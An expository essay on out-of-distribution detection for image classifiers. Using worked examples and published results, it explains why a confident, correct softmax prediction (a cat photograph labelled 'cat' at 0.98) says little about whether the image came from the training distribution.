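# Does a confident image classification show that the image came from the training distribution?

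## The cat photograph and the meanings of "in-distribution"

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on a large set of labeled pictures and then use it to label new ones. Many also run an out-of-distribution detector, a second program meant to pick out pictures that do not come from the same source as the training pictures. They do this because a classifier that is accurate on pictures from its training source may do much worse on pictures from elsewhere, such as scans from another hospital's machines.

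The classifier and the detector can appear to contradict each other. A classifier correctly labels a photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.98, but the detector gives it a high out-of-distribution score, although it came from the same source as the training pictures. Someone who doesn't know where the photograph came from must judge how much the confident, correct label shows about its origin. That depends on what the two numbers measure and on what "in-distribution" means. Researchers use the term in at least three senses, which can give different answers for the same picture.

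### How the classifier arrives at 0.98

The network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the photograph logits of 6 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "horse". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 411.8, so the probabilities are 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). They often use it by itself as a simple detector of unfamiliar pictures, on the assumption that such pictures tend to produce lower values.

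The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. The list has no entry for "none of these", and the formula does not account for how common such pictures are in the training source.

The detector in this case computes a different number, the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Some detectors derive it from the logits. Others use the features, the vector that the network computes for an image just before its last layer, and measure, for instance, how far that vector lies from those of the training images. Here, a higher OOD score means that an image looks less like the training images, though many papers use the opposite convention. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every image that scores above it, including the cat photograph.

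### Three questions about one photograph

The output "cat, 0.98" gives the class on the list that best fits the picture and indicates how wide its margin is over the other classes. Whether the label is right and whether the photograph came from the training distribution are two separate questions. A person can usually settle the first by looking at the photograph. The training distribution is the process that produced the training images, regarded as a source of further images. An image from this process is a member, or in-distribution (ID), and an image from any other source is out-of-distribution (OOD).

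Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a family of detectors rests on confusing the first of these questions with the last. In their example, a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane "cat" or "dog" if it has features that separate the two animals, because the network's training never required it to learn what distinguishes both from airplanes. Networks can also be uncertain about images that do come from the training distribution. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and the standard test bed for this research, contains many pictures that show objects of several classes. Li and colleagues found that networks were markedly less certain about these pictures than about others in ImageNet.

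The correctness of a label also does not show whether the image came from the training distribution. A classifier with 90% accuracy on new images from its training source mislabels one in ten of them, and it may correctly label a cat in a photograph from a source that its developers never used.

### Why the pixels cannot settle membership

Suppose a script built the training set by picking public pictures at random from a photo-sharing site. A veterinary clinic keeps its own archive of patient photographs, and one owner posts the clinic's picture of her cat on the site, so identical copies of the file are now in both places. The picture is a draw from the training distribution if the script picks it from the site, but a draw from another source if a clerk takes it from the clinic's archive. A detector that uses only the pixels must give the picture the same score in both cases, so it will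 be wrong in one of them.

The pixels can support a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a picture if it came from the training source divided by its probability if it did not. This ratio may be very large or very small, but if both sources can produce the picture, it is neither infinite nor zero, and some doubt about the origin remains.

Formal statements of the detection task tend to obscure this. *COMBOOD* (2026), which proposes a new detector, defines the target as a function of the image that equals 1 if the image came from the distribution of the training images and 0 otherwise. Where two sources overlap, no function of the image alone can be correct for every draw. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves a more severe limit for a setting with a single training class and an unknown proportion of OOD images. For detectors built from fully connected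 networks, and for detectors that apply a threshold to a score, overlap between the ID and OOD distributions makes the task unlearnable, meaning that no training method is guaranteed to approach the lowest error its family of detectors allows, however many training images it receives. With several classes, the theorem's conditions can fail, and the paper conjectures that detection is then learnable in some special cases despite the overlap.

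Exact duplicates are rare, so for most pictures the overlap is a matter of degree. But the example shows that membership depends on how an image was obtained. Download logs or camera records can provide evidence of this that closer inspection of the picture cannot.

Whether an image came from the training distribution is also a different question from whether that file was in the training set. The training set is a finite list of files, while the training distribution is the process that produced them and could produce more. Developers normally hold some images back for testing, and these images come from the training distribution even though the network never trained on them. The cat photograph may well be new to the network too. Privacy researchers use "membership inference" for the narrower task of determining whether a model trained on a particular record.

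Every training file, on the other hand, is a member, including files the collectors didn't want. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes collected data as a mixture in which a share 1 − η comes from the distribution of normal examples and a share η, the contamination rate, comes from something else. If the script on the photo site occasionally picks up a drawing of a cat, drawings are a small part of the training distribution, and another drawing that arrives by the same route is also a member.

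### Two kinds of shift

Images from another source can differ from the training images in two broad ways. Under covariate shift, the images look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when they are sketches instead of photographs or were taken in dim light. Under semantic shift, the images belong to classes that are not on the classifier's list. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x), the distribution of images, while P(y|x), the distribution of labels given an image, stays fixed. It defines semantic shift as the appearance of labels that have probability zero in the training distribution. Semantic shift normally changes how the images look as well, since pictures of airplanes do not look like pictures of cats.

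A small experiment in the same paper closely resembles the cat case. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, which a standard network had labelled correctly with nearly 100% confidence. The label stayed correct and the confidence fell only to 98%, still higher than for 95.3% of the images in their collection of new classes. The ostrich's ranking dropped much further on three other detectors. Before the zoom, each ranked it as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class images. Afterwards, the figures fell to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%.

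Whether the zoomed ostrich picture is still a member of the training distribution has no definite answer until someone specifies which process counts as the source. If the source is only the process used to collect ImageNet, the picture is not a member, because the collectors did not zoom in on pictures. But many training recipes randomly crop and enlarge pictures before the network processes them, and a developer who counts that step as part of the source would call the zoomed picture a member.

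### Three definitions in use

The discussion so far has defined "in-distribution" by source. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) likewise defines the in-distribution as the distribution the training data came from, and the task as deciding whether an image from a mixture of sources came from it.

Most work on OOD detection defines "in-distribution" by class list. An image is ID if its true class is one of the training classes, whatever the image looks like. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) recommend this definition for most machine learning tasks, so that "distribution" means the distribution of labels.

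A more recent definition depends on whether the model classifies the image correctly. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) assign each image +1 if the classifier's label matches the true label and −1 if it does not. The detector should accept the +1 images and reject the −1 images. Averly and Chao call these acceptance and rejection "cases" rather than ID and OOD images, but other authors have applied the ID and OOD labels to their scheme.

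The table applies the definitions to four pictures.

| Picture and classifier | By source | By class list | By correct classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flagged cat photograph, labelled "cat" | ID | ID | ID |
| A pencil sketch of a cat, shown to a classifier whose training source supplied only photographs | OOD | ID | ID if the classifier labels it "cat", otherwise OOD |
| A cat, shown to a classifier for dogs and vehicles | OOD | OOD, unless "dog" in effect means "animal" | OOD, unless "dog" in effect means "animal" and the classifier chooses it |
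| An airplane, shown to a classifier for cats and dogs | OOD | OOD | OOD |

The detector's flag on the cat photograph is a mistake under all three definitions. They also agree on the airplane, but they disagree on the sketch, and most of the disagreement in the literature is about covariate shift in general. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, notes that some researchers reserve the term OOD for new classes while others include changes of style, context or domain. Some papers use two definitions at once. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) characterises OOD data by labels outside the training list, but then describes the goal as deciding which of two image distributions a sample belongs to. These two definitions classify a sketch of a cat differently.

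### What speaks for each

The source definition takes the word "distribution" literally, and replacing the classifier does not change whether an image counts as in-distribution. The definition also suits uses in which a model should not operate outside its training conditions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues prefer class lists but make an exception for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where they say a model should be very conservative and make predictions only for images from exactly the training distribution.

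Its weakness shows when researchers turn it into a test, commonly by taking one dataset as ID and treating others as OOD. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this asks a detector to separate the dogs in CIFAR, a collection of very small pictures, from the dogs in ImageNet, though the difference in appearance is negligible. Ahmed (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, suspects that progress on such tests may mean getting better at recognising the idiosyncrasies of datasets. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining OOD by a mere difference in distribution and propose four narrower kinds of OOD data instead. These objections have force if the aim is a useful classifier, but less if someone needs to know where a picture came from, because a dataset's idiosyncrasies are then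 legitimate evidence.

One reason to define "in-distribution" by the class list is that people ordinarily expect a cat classifier to recognise cats in new styles and settings. A detector that rejected every unfamiliar-looking cat would take away the ability that developers work hardest to build. Rejecting images from new classes is different, because the classifier has no right answer available for them. The definition is also easy to apply, because a person with the class list and the picture can usually tell whether the picture is in-distribution without knowing the file's history.

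Averly and Chao argue for their definition from the same expectation, but add that classifiers meet it to different degrees. A robust network labels many sketches correctly, so rejecting those sketches discards correct predictions, while a weak network gets most sketches wrong and should reject them. They show that two older policies are special cases of their scheme. Accepting all covariate-shifted images amounts to assuming that the classifier never errs on them, and rejecting them all amounts to assuming that it always does.

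Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, offer some support from real photography. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them under different lights and camera settings. The OOD scores of these photographs covered the whole range from those of typical members to those of textures that belong to no training class. Baek and colleagues conclude that treating such images as all ID or all OOD leads to large errors, and they favour Averly and Chao's criterion. Part of the spread arose because some settings were so extreme that the pictures lost essential visual detail, but this is also a reason not to treat all the images the same way.

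The drawback of this definition is that whether an image is in-distribution depends on the network, not only on the image and its source. The same sketch can be in-distribution for one network and out-of-distribution for another, and an image from the training distribution counts as out-of-distribution if the network misclassifies it. Detecting misclassified images is worthwhile, but it is a different aim from detecting images that came from outside the training distribution.

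The choice of definition changes which detector looks best. Detectors are often summarised by AUROC, the probability that the detector's score rates a random member as more member-like than a random OOD image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another common measure is FPR95, the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of members. Both depend on which images count as members. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang et al.) compared plain confidence with the maximum logit, a score that skips the softmax step, using the same 13 networks and the same photographs of training and new classes under both definitions. Averaged over the networks, the maximum logit had a slightly higher AUROC under the class-list definition (0.805 against 0.798), while confidence had the higher AUROC under the definition by correct classification (0.869 against 0.841).

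The cat photograph is in-distribution by class list, because it plainly shows a cat and "cat" is on the list, and by correct classification, because the label is right. Only the definition by source leaves open what a confidence of 0.98 shows. From here on, "in-distribution", "member" and "OOD" therefore refer to the source, unless another definition is specified.

### Unclear class boundaries

Class labels do not determine which rule a network has learned, so they may not settle whether an image belongs to a new class, as the third row of the table indicates. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles. The network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, since nothing in its training distinguishes the two rules. A cat belongs to a new class if the label means "dog", but it is an unusual example of a known class if the label in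 effect means "animal".

How finely developers divide the classes also affects whether a network's output differs between familiar and new kinds of images. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) compares two ways of labeling ImageNet dogs for training, then tests on breeds absent from the training data. Confidence on the new breeds was distributed almost exactly as on the known ones when the training labels grouped the breeds together, but the two distributions differed clearly when each breed had its own label. A network's output may therefore change little when images differ only in ways that the training labels ignore.

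Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky met several such problems when they tried to assemble pictures that were certain to show new classes. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Earlier test collections had counted "pastry dough" as a new class although "dough" was a training class. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree doesn't link the two. A viola and a violin are hard to tell apart unless they are side by side, and nearly every picture labeled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a training class. To avoid these problems, the researchers removed everything under "organism" and all broader and narrower terms of the training classes, and redefined the training classes at the most general level that still kept them distinct. They then spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by hand and another 6 hours reviewing the images.

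Defining "in-distribution" by source avoids these disputes over words, because how a picture was obtained does not depend on what its label means. The description of the source can itself be vague, as it was with the zoomed ostrich, but a developer can remove that vagueness by writing down the collection steps.

### Outliers

A rare image can still come from the training distribution. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a distribution of cats. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution, while a LaPerm, an uncommon curly-haired cat breed, is an outlier because it is an improbable draw from the cat distribution. If one in 5,000 cat photographs from the training source shows a LaPerm, a training set with 50,000 cat photographs will contain about ten LaPerms, all of them from the training distribution.

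Usage varies here too. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) makes the same distinction with horses, calling a zebra an anomaly and a Falabella, a very small breed, an outlier. But it reserves "out-of-distribution" for images outside the training classes. "Outlier detection" also names a separate task, finding the items in a given collection that differ from the majority, with no division into training and test images.

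The *Unifying Review* does not maintain the distinction between outlier and anomaly. It formally defines an anomaly as any point where the density of normal data is at or below some threshold, and says that the methods for finding improbable points are essentially the same whatever the points are called. This simplification is sensible for building detectors, but it removes the difference that matters when interpreting a flag, since such a detector responds to the LaPerm and the dog for the same reason. The flagged cat may be an unusual animal, or an ordinary one in an odd pose or poor light. In any of these cases, if the photograph came from the training source, it is a member and the flag is a false alarm.

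## What a softmax output leaves out

Bayes' rule shows why a classifier can correctly assign 0.98 confidence to an unusual cat photograph even if the training source hardly ever produces such photographs.

### What Bayes' rule divides out

Write x for an image and y for its class. Training pushes the softmax output towards p(y|x), the probability of class y among images from the training source that look like x. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, note that softmax is the correct function for turning logits into an estimate of this probability under cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Bayes' rule breaks the probability down as follows:

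p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The term p(x|y) is the density of images like x within class y, and p(y) is the share of training-source images in that class. The denominator p(x), the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes, is the density of images like x in the whole training source. Dividing by p(x) removes this density from the result. If one picture is a million times rarer than another in every class, its numerator and denominator are both a million times smaller, so the two pictures have the same class probabilities.

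The effect can be seen in an example that replaces the image with a single number, x. Suppose that x is normally distributed with mean −2 for dogs and 2 for cats, that the standard deviation is 1 for both, and that the two classes are equally common. The density for cats divided by the density for dogs is then e^(4x), so the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), the sigmoid of 4x. The confidence is the sigmoid of 4|x|.

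| x | Confidence | Density p(x) | Share of members at least this far from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.999999998 | 0.0022 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1 to 17 decimal places | 2.5 × 10^(−15) | 6 × 10^(−14)% |

The point x = 5 corresponds to the flagged cat photograph. It lies three standard deviations from the mean of its class. About one member in 740 is at least as far from 0, so a training set of 50,000 would contain about 67 such points. The classifier's near-certain output is justified, since only about two in a billion members with this value are dogs. But the density is 90 times lower than at x = 2, so a detector that measures density will give the point a high OOD score.

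Confidence is even higher at x = 10, although the training source would need over a quadrillion draws to produce a single value that far out. Confidence is lowest at x = 0, where members are 24 times denser than at x = 5. Suppose one detector uses confidence, another uses density, and each flags 5% of members. The confidence detector flags values between about −0.43 and 0.43, where the classes overlap. The density detector flags values more than about 3.6 from zero, so the two detectors never flag the same value.

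### The level of the logits

Softmax's counterpart to the division by p(x) is its division of each logit's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding a number c to every logit multiplies each exponential and the sum by e^c, which cancels, so only the differences between logits affect the output. In the previous section's example, logits of 6, 2 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.980. Logits of 106, 102 and 100 give exactly the same result.

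The cross-entropy training loss also stays the same when all of an image's logits shift by the same amount, because it is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. The shift can differ from one image to the next.

In the one-dimensional example, two networks can have different logits but give the same class probabilities for every x, and therefore have the same loss on any training set. The first network computes logits of 2x for "cat" and −2x for "dog". The second computes the logarithm of p(x|y) p(y) for each class, so the exponentials of its logits add up to p(x). Between x = 2 and x = 5, the larger logit rises from 4 to 10 in the first network and falls from −1.6 to −6.1 in the second. The second network's logits depend on how common a value is, while the first network's larger logit is higher at x = 5, even though that value is rarer.

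The loss does not favor either network. In practice, the architecture, the penalty on large weights and the course of training influence the overall level of the logits, so the level may carry some information about how familiar an image is. Energy and maximum-logit scores are designed to use that information, but softmax discards the level.

### Far from the training data

In the example, confidence approaches 1 as x moves away from both classes. Hein and his co-authors prove that the same happens in neural networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These networks include most convolutional networks for images.

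Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Then, for almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

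In the proof, the input αx moves along a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one after leaving it, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. There, every logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. Except for a negligible set of starting inputs, one class's logit has the highest rate, so its lead over every other logit grows without limit and the class's softmax probability approaches 1.

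Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, reach a related result by a different route, assuming that each class probability steadily rises or steadily falls as any one feature of the input grows. This is plausible for some medical and financial data. They show that the network's output stops changing as a single feature goes to infinity, which they interpret as high confidence. They extend the argument to averages over several networks and to common measures of disagreement between them.

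In a radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped terms centred on the training examples, and every term fades to zero with distance. Far from all the training data, the logits are therefore nearly equal, and each of the K classes has a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove this too, and give an explicit formula for the distance required. Softmax thus produces high confidence far from the training data only if the differences between the logits keep growing.

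An RBF network gives better warning far from the training data, but its output is not necessarily a better estimate of p(y|x). In the one-dimensional example, an input from the training source with the value 10 would almost certainly be a cat, so a confidence of one half would be wrong. The near-certainty at x = 10 is correct about the class of such an input, and is misleading only as evidence that the input came from the training source.

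Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires multiplying an input by ever larger factors and pixel values can only range from 0 to 1. Their experiments suggest that this restriction offers less protection than one might hope. They multiplied images of random noise until a standard network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on small colour photographs. They then moved all pixel values back into the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the network, still received more than 95% confidence. These images are valid inputs, though a camera would be unlikely to produce them.

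### Temperature scaling and calibration

A common correction for overconfident networks is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number T before applying softmax. Developers choose T using held-out images from the training source. With T = 10, the confidence in the one-dimensional example falls from 0.9997 to 0.69 at x = 2, but only to 0.88 at x = 5 and 0.98 at x = 10. The correction lowers the confidence of typical members most and leaves the order of the points unchanged. With more than two classes, it can change how some images rank by confidence, but it still uses only the differences between logits. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem holds at any fixed temperature, because a logit lead that grows without limit still does so after division by T. Rejecting images with low confidence fails for the same reason.

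Temperature scaling is meant to calibrate a classifier. A classifier is calibrated if, among all members to which it gives a confidence of about 0.98, it labels 98% correctly. Calibration is an average over members, so it doesn't constrain the classifier's output on images from elsewhere. The classifier in the one-dimensional example is perfectly calibrated, since its output is exactly p(y|x), yet it is almost certain at x = 10. A developer could replace its output beyond that point with any other number, and no realistic calibration test would detect the change, because no test set would contain a member from there.

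Good calibration helps in judging whether a label is right if the image comes from the training distribution. Reading a calibrated 0.98 as a 98% probability of "cat" already assumes that it does, so the score cannot be used to establish this. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that calibration methods do not cure overconfidence on out-of-distribution data.

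### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

On standard tests, confidence separates images in the training distribution from other images clearly better than chance, as the error rates in the next section show. So confidence must have some connection with p(x). Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, attribute this to two side effects of training deep networks.

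The first concerns the last layer, which stores a weight vector for each class and computes the class's logit as the dot product of that vector and the image's features. Pearce and his co-authors found that trained networks give these vectors similar lengths and spread them almost evenly. With three classes, an even spread puts them 120 degrees apart. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this arrangement minimises the training loss. It also enlarges the region between the classes where confidence is low, so more unfamiliar images can fall there.

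To test whether the arrangement of the last-layer vectors matters, the researchers trained small networks on three classes of handwritten digits, with the vectors fixed in various positions. Every network classified at least 99.2% of new digits correctly. Confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.989 when the vectors were evenly spread, and 0.695 to 0.736 in three less favourable arrangements. Two classifiers that label images from the training distribution equally well can differ greatly in how confidently they classify other images.

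The second side effect is filtering. A deep network tends to keep the information that separates its classes and to discard the rest. An unfamiliar image usually lacks the distinguishing marks of the training classes or shows them in odd combinations. Its feature vector is then shorter than usual, or does not point clearly towards any class. Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula for K classes, which assumes an ideal last layer:

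confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−r (1/(K − 1) + m)))

Here r is the length of the feature vector, and m is the cosine of the angle between it and the nearest class vector, so m = 1 when the two point in the same direction. With three classes, r = 5 and m = 1 give a confidence of 0.999. Halving both r and m lowers the confidence to 0.86.

In one demonstration of the filter, the researchers trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and then fed it more than 100 million random patterns. For each digit, the patterns with the highest confidence all showed rough traces of that digit. If the network extrapolated arbitrarily in every direction, its highest-confidence patterns would not be expected to look like digits.

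These findings do not contradict the theorem about ReLU networks, because "far" means something different in each paper. Hein and colleagues move away from the data by scaling up an input, which lengthens its feature vector. Pearce and colleagues consider ordinary images from unfamiliar collections, with pixel values in the normal range. These images tend to have shorter feature vectors.

Pearce and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from low-dimensional illustrations, and the warning applies to the one-dimensional example. When the input is a single number, the network has nothing to filter out, and the only way to move away from the training data is to magnify a typical value. The example therefore exaggerates how confident an image network will be about a random unfamiliar image. The point about p(x) still holds in any number of dimensions, since Bayes' rule removes p(x)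 from the class probabilities of a photograph just as it does for a single number.

### The airplane and the cat-or-dog classifier

Four years after Pearce and colleagues, Li and colleagues published the argument from the previous section that nothing in its training makes a cat-or-dog classifier learn what sets an airplane apart. Both papers start from the premise that training keeps the features useful for telling the classes apart and neglects the others. Pearce and colleagues infer that an airplane will usually show few of the marks of a cat or a dog and will receive low confidence, while Li and colleagues infer that an airplane could still show one of those marks by accident. For instance, if the network separates cats from dogs partly by pointed shapes, the wings might be enough for a confident "cat".

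A network can confidently classify images unlike any it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled them trucks, and its confidence on the dogs had almost the same distribution as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups. A much larger network, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was similarly confident about many pictures of striped textures. Pearce and colleagues report a similar failure, in which a network trained on a few types of clothing mistook digits for ankle boots.

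They also estimated how much each cause of failure contributes. They trained networks on five collections of small images, covering digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects, and tested each network on the other four collections. Entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread and performs slightly better than confidence, had an average AUROC of 0.884, which is 0.116 below a perfect score. The researchers attribute 0.042 of this shortfall to OOD images in regions of high confidence and to members that are hard to classify. They attribute the other 0.074 to overlap, where members and OOD images have the same features, so no score computed from those features can separate them. This split depends on their model of how members' features are distributed, because any error in that model counts as overlap. Even so, they attribute more of the shortfall to overlap,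 which Li and colleagues later made central to their argument.

Pearce and colleagues expected that pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large and varied collection, would reduce the overlap. In their test the overlap almost disappeared, but the test required telling apart things as different as flowers and satellite images. On the harder task of separating ImageNet from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that performance improved very slowly with larger networks and more data. The networks that did much better than others of similar accuracy had been pre-trained on the larger image collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. This fits the argument about incentives, because that pre-training rewarded learning the features in question.

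The reply therefore shows that confidence is some evidence that an image came from the training distribution. It explains why an airplane will often receive lower confidence than a cat, but it doesn't show that any particular airplane will. Pearce and colleagues also restrict their results to unrelated collections of images whose classes are easy to tell apart.

The reply helps least with the cat photograph. If that photograph is not a member, it is most likely a cat photograph from some other source, which would still have the ears, eyes and fur that the network uses to recognise cats. The filter keeps these features and tends to discard the lighting, background and camera traces that might have revealed the source. We should therefore expect high confidence whether or not the photograph is a member.

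### An extra class for everything else

Adding an ordinary class for "none of these" and training it on images from other sources may not fix the problem, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies to a network with one more class. Far from the data, the fastest-growing logit may still belong to "cat".

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues change how the network computes the extra logit. The logits of the normal classes are weighted sums of the features. For the extra class, the network squares each feature first and uses only positive weights. Squares grow faster than the features themselves, so the extra logit overtakes the others when the features grow large. The researchers prove that scaling up an input cannot make the confidence in a normal class approach 1. For ReLU networks, under the same condition as in the earlier theorem, they also prove that the extra class eventually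 becomes the most probable along almost every direction.

They also note that networks with layer normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within fixed bounds, avoid the original problem because their logits cannot grow without limit. But bounded logits can still give high confidence. With two classes, a difference of 10 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.99995.

The guarantee covers only what happens far from the data, as the one-dimensional example shows. The logits are still 2x for "cat" and −2x for "dog", with an extra class whose logit is 0.5x² − 4. At x = 10 the extra logit is 46 and the "cat" logit is 20, so the extra class wins easily. At x = 5 they are 8.5 and 10, and the network still classifies the input as "cat", with a probability of 0.82. If the constant is −2 instead of −4, the extra logit at x = 5 is 10.5, and the network rejects a genuine member.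 Both versions satisfy the theorem. Where the boundary falls near the data depends on the training, particularly on the images used to represent "everything else".

The experiments show the same division. Rashid and colleagues trained networks on five image collections, using 300,000 assorted images as examples of the extra class. They then tested the networks on random noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000. With the threshold set to accept 95% of members, standard networks accepted 99.4% to 100% of the noise, and the new networks accepted none.

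Results on ordinary images were mixed. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, the share of CIFAR-100 pictures wrongly accepted fell from 58.8% with the standard network to 27.3%. For networks trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, the share rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.5%. An ordinary extra class without the squared features achieved 26.5% and 79.4% on the same two tests. The gain on the first test therefore seems to come from the additional training images, while the squared features provide the guarantee far from the training data.

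Li and colleagues examined how much the choice of images for the extra class matters. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

Cat photographs from other sources are harder for this method to handle. If the developers leave them out of the extra class, the network has no examples from which to learn the difference. If the developers include them, they train the network to reject some cats, although its main task is to recognise cats wherever they appear.

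## How much one confident prediction is worth as evidence

High confidence is evidence that an image came from the training distribution if it is more common among images from that distribution than among other images, even if it is common among both. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it random noise. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%, but confidence still separated the digits from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90, which means that a random digit received higher confidence than a random noise image 90% of the time.

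### Confident about noise, more confident about digits

Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. A mean confidence of 0.91 is high for noise, but a network that mislabels only 1.7% of new digits is usually even more confident about digits. For example, if 95% of digits and 30% of noise images received a confidence above 0.995, and the remaining noise images averaged 0.87, the mean for all noise images would be about 0.91. Values below 0.995 would be 14 times as common among noise images as among digits, so a confidence of 0.91 would suggest noise.

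Hendrycks and Gimpel tested nine pairings of a training collection with another kind of image, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The table gives six of these pairings.

| Training images | Other images | Mean confidence on the other images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform random noise | 83% | 0.99 |
| MNIST | Gaussian random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
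| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian random noise | 77% | 0.88 |

The CIFAR-100 network was much less confident about the scenes than the CIFAR-10 network, but its confidence separated them less well from its own members. It had a hundred classes and mislabelled 20.7% of new members, so it was probably less confident about members too. Mean confidence on unfamiliar images is therefore a poor guide to how well confidence detects them.

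AUROC also doesn't give the probability that a particular image is a member, because it doesn't depend on how common members are. In the MNIST test with equal numbers of digits and Gaussian noise images, AUROC was 0.90. With all five kinds of other images combined, there were about four other images for every digit, and AUROC was 0.91. But average precision, which is roughly the share of members among the accepted images averaged over all thresholds, fell from 0.90 to 0.76.

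### From frequencies to a probability

The likelihood ratio described earlier for whole pictures also works for a single number computed from them. Someone who wants to know what a confidence of 0.98 is worth can find out in four steps:

1. Name the alternative source, meaning the place the image most plausibly came from if it is not a member.
2. Using the same network, measure how often held-out members reach this confidence, and how often images from the alternative source do.
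3. Divide the first frequency by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio.
4. Multiply the prior odds of membership by this ratio to get the new odds.

The prior is the probability that an image came from the training distribution, judged before anyone looks at the classifier's confidence. If, according to upload records, nine in ten images reach the classifier through the process that supplied the training images, the prior is 90%, which corresponds to odds of 9 (90% divided by 10%). A confident prediction leaves this probability unchanged if it is equally likely for images from inside and outside the training distribution (a likelihood ratio of 1), and lowers it if it is less likely for images from inside (a ratio below 1).

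Computing a likelihood ratio requires specifying where else the image might have come from. Li and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge of how common an image is among members does not determine whether it came from somewhere else. In their one-dimensional example, members follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alternative source follows one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The likelihood ratio at a value x is then e^(2 − 2x). At x = −3, a rare value for a member, the ratio is about 3,000 in favour of membership. If only the alternative source's mean changed, to −2, the ratio at that point would be about 0.02, which is strong evidence against membership.

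### Ratios from published tests

Researchers seldom report how often networks reach a particular confidence, but they usually report FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution images that pass a threshold set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass. The likelihood ratio for passing that threshold is therefore 0.95 divided by FPR95, which gives a coarse estimate of how much evidence one confident prediction provides.

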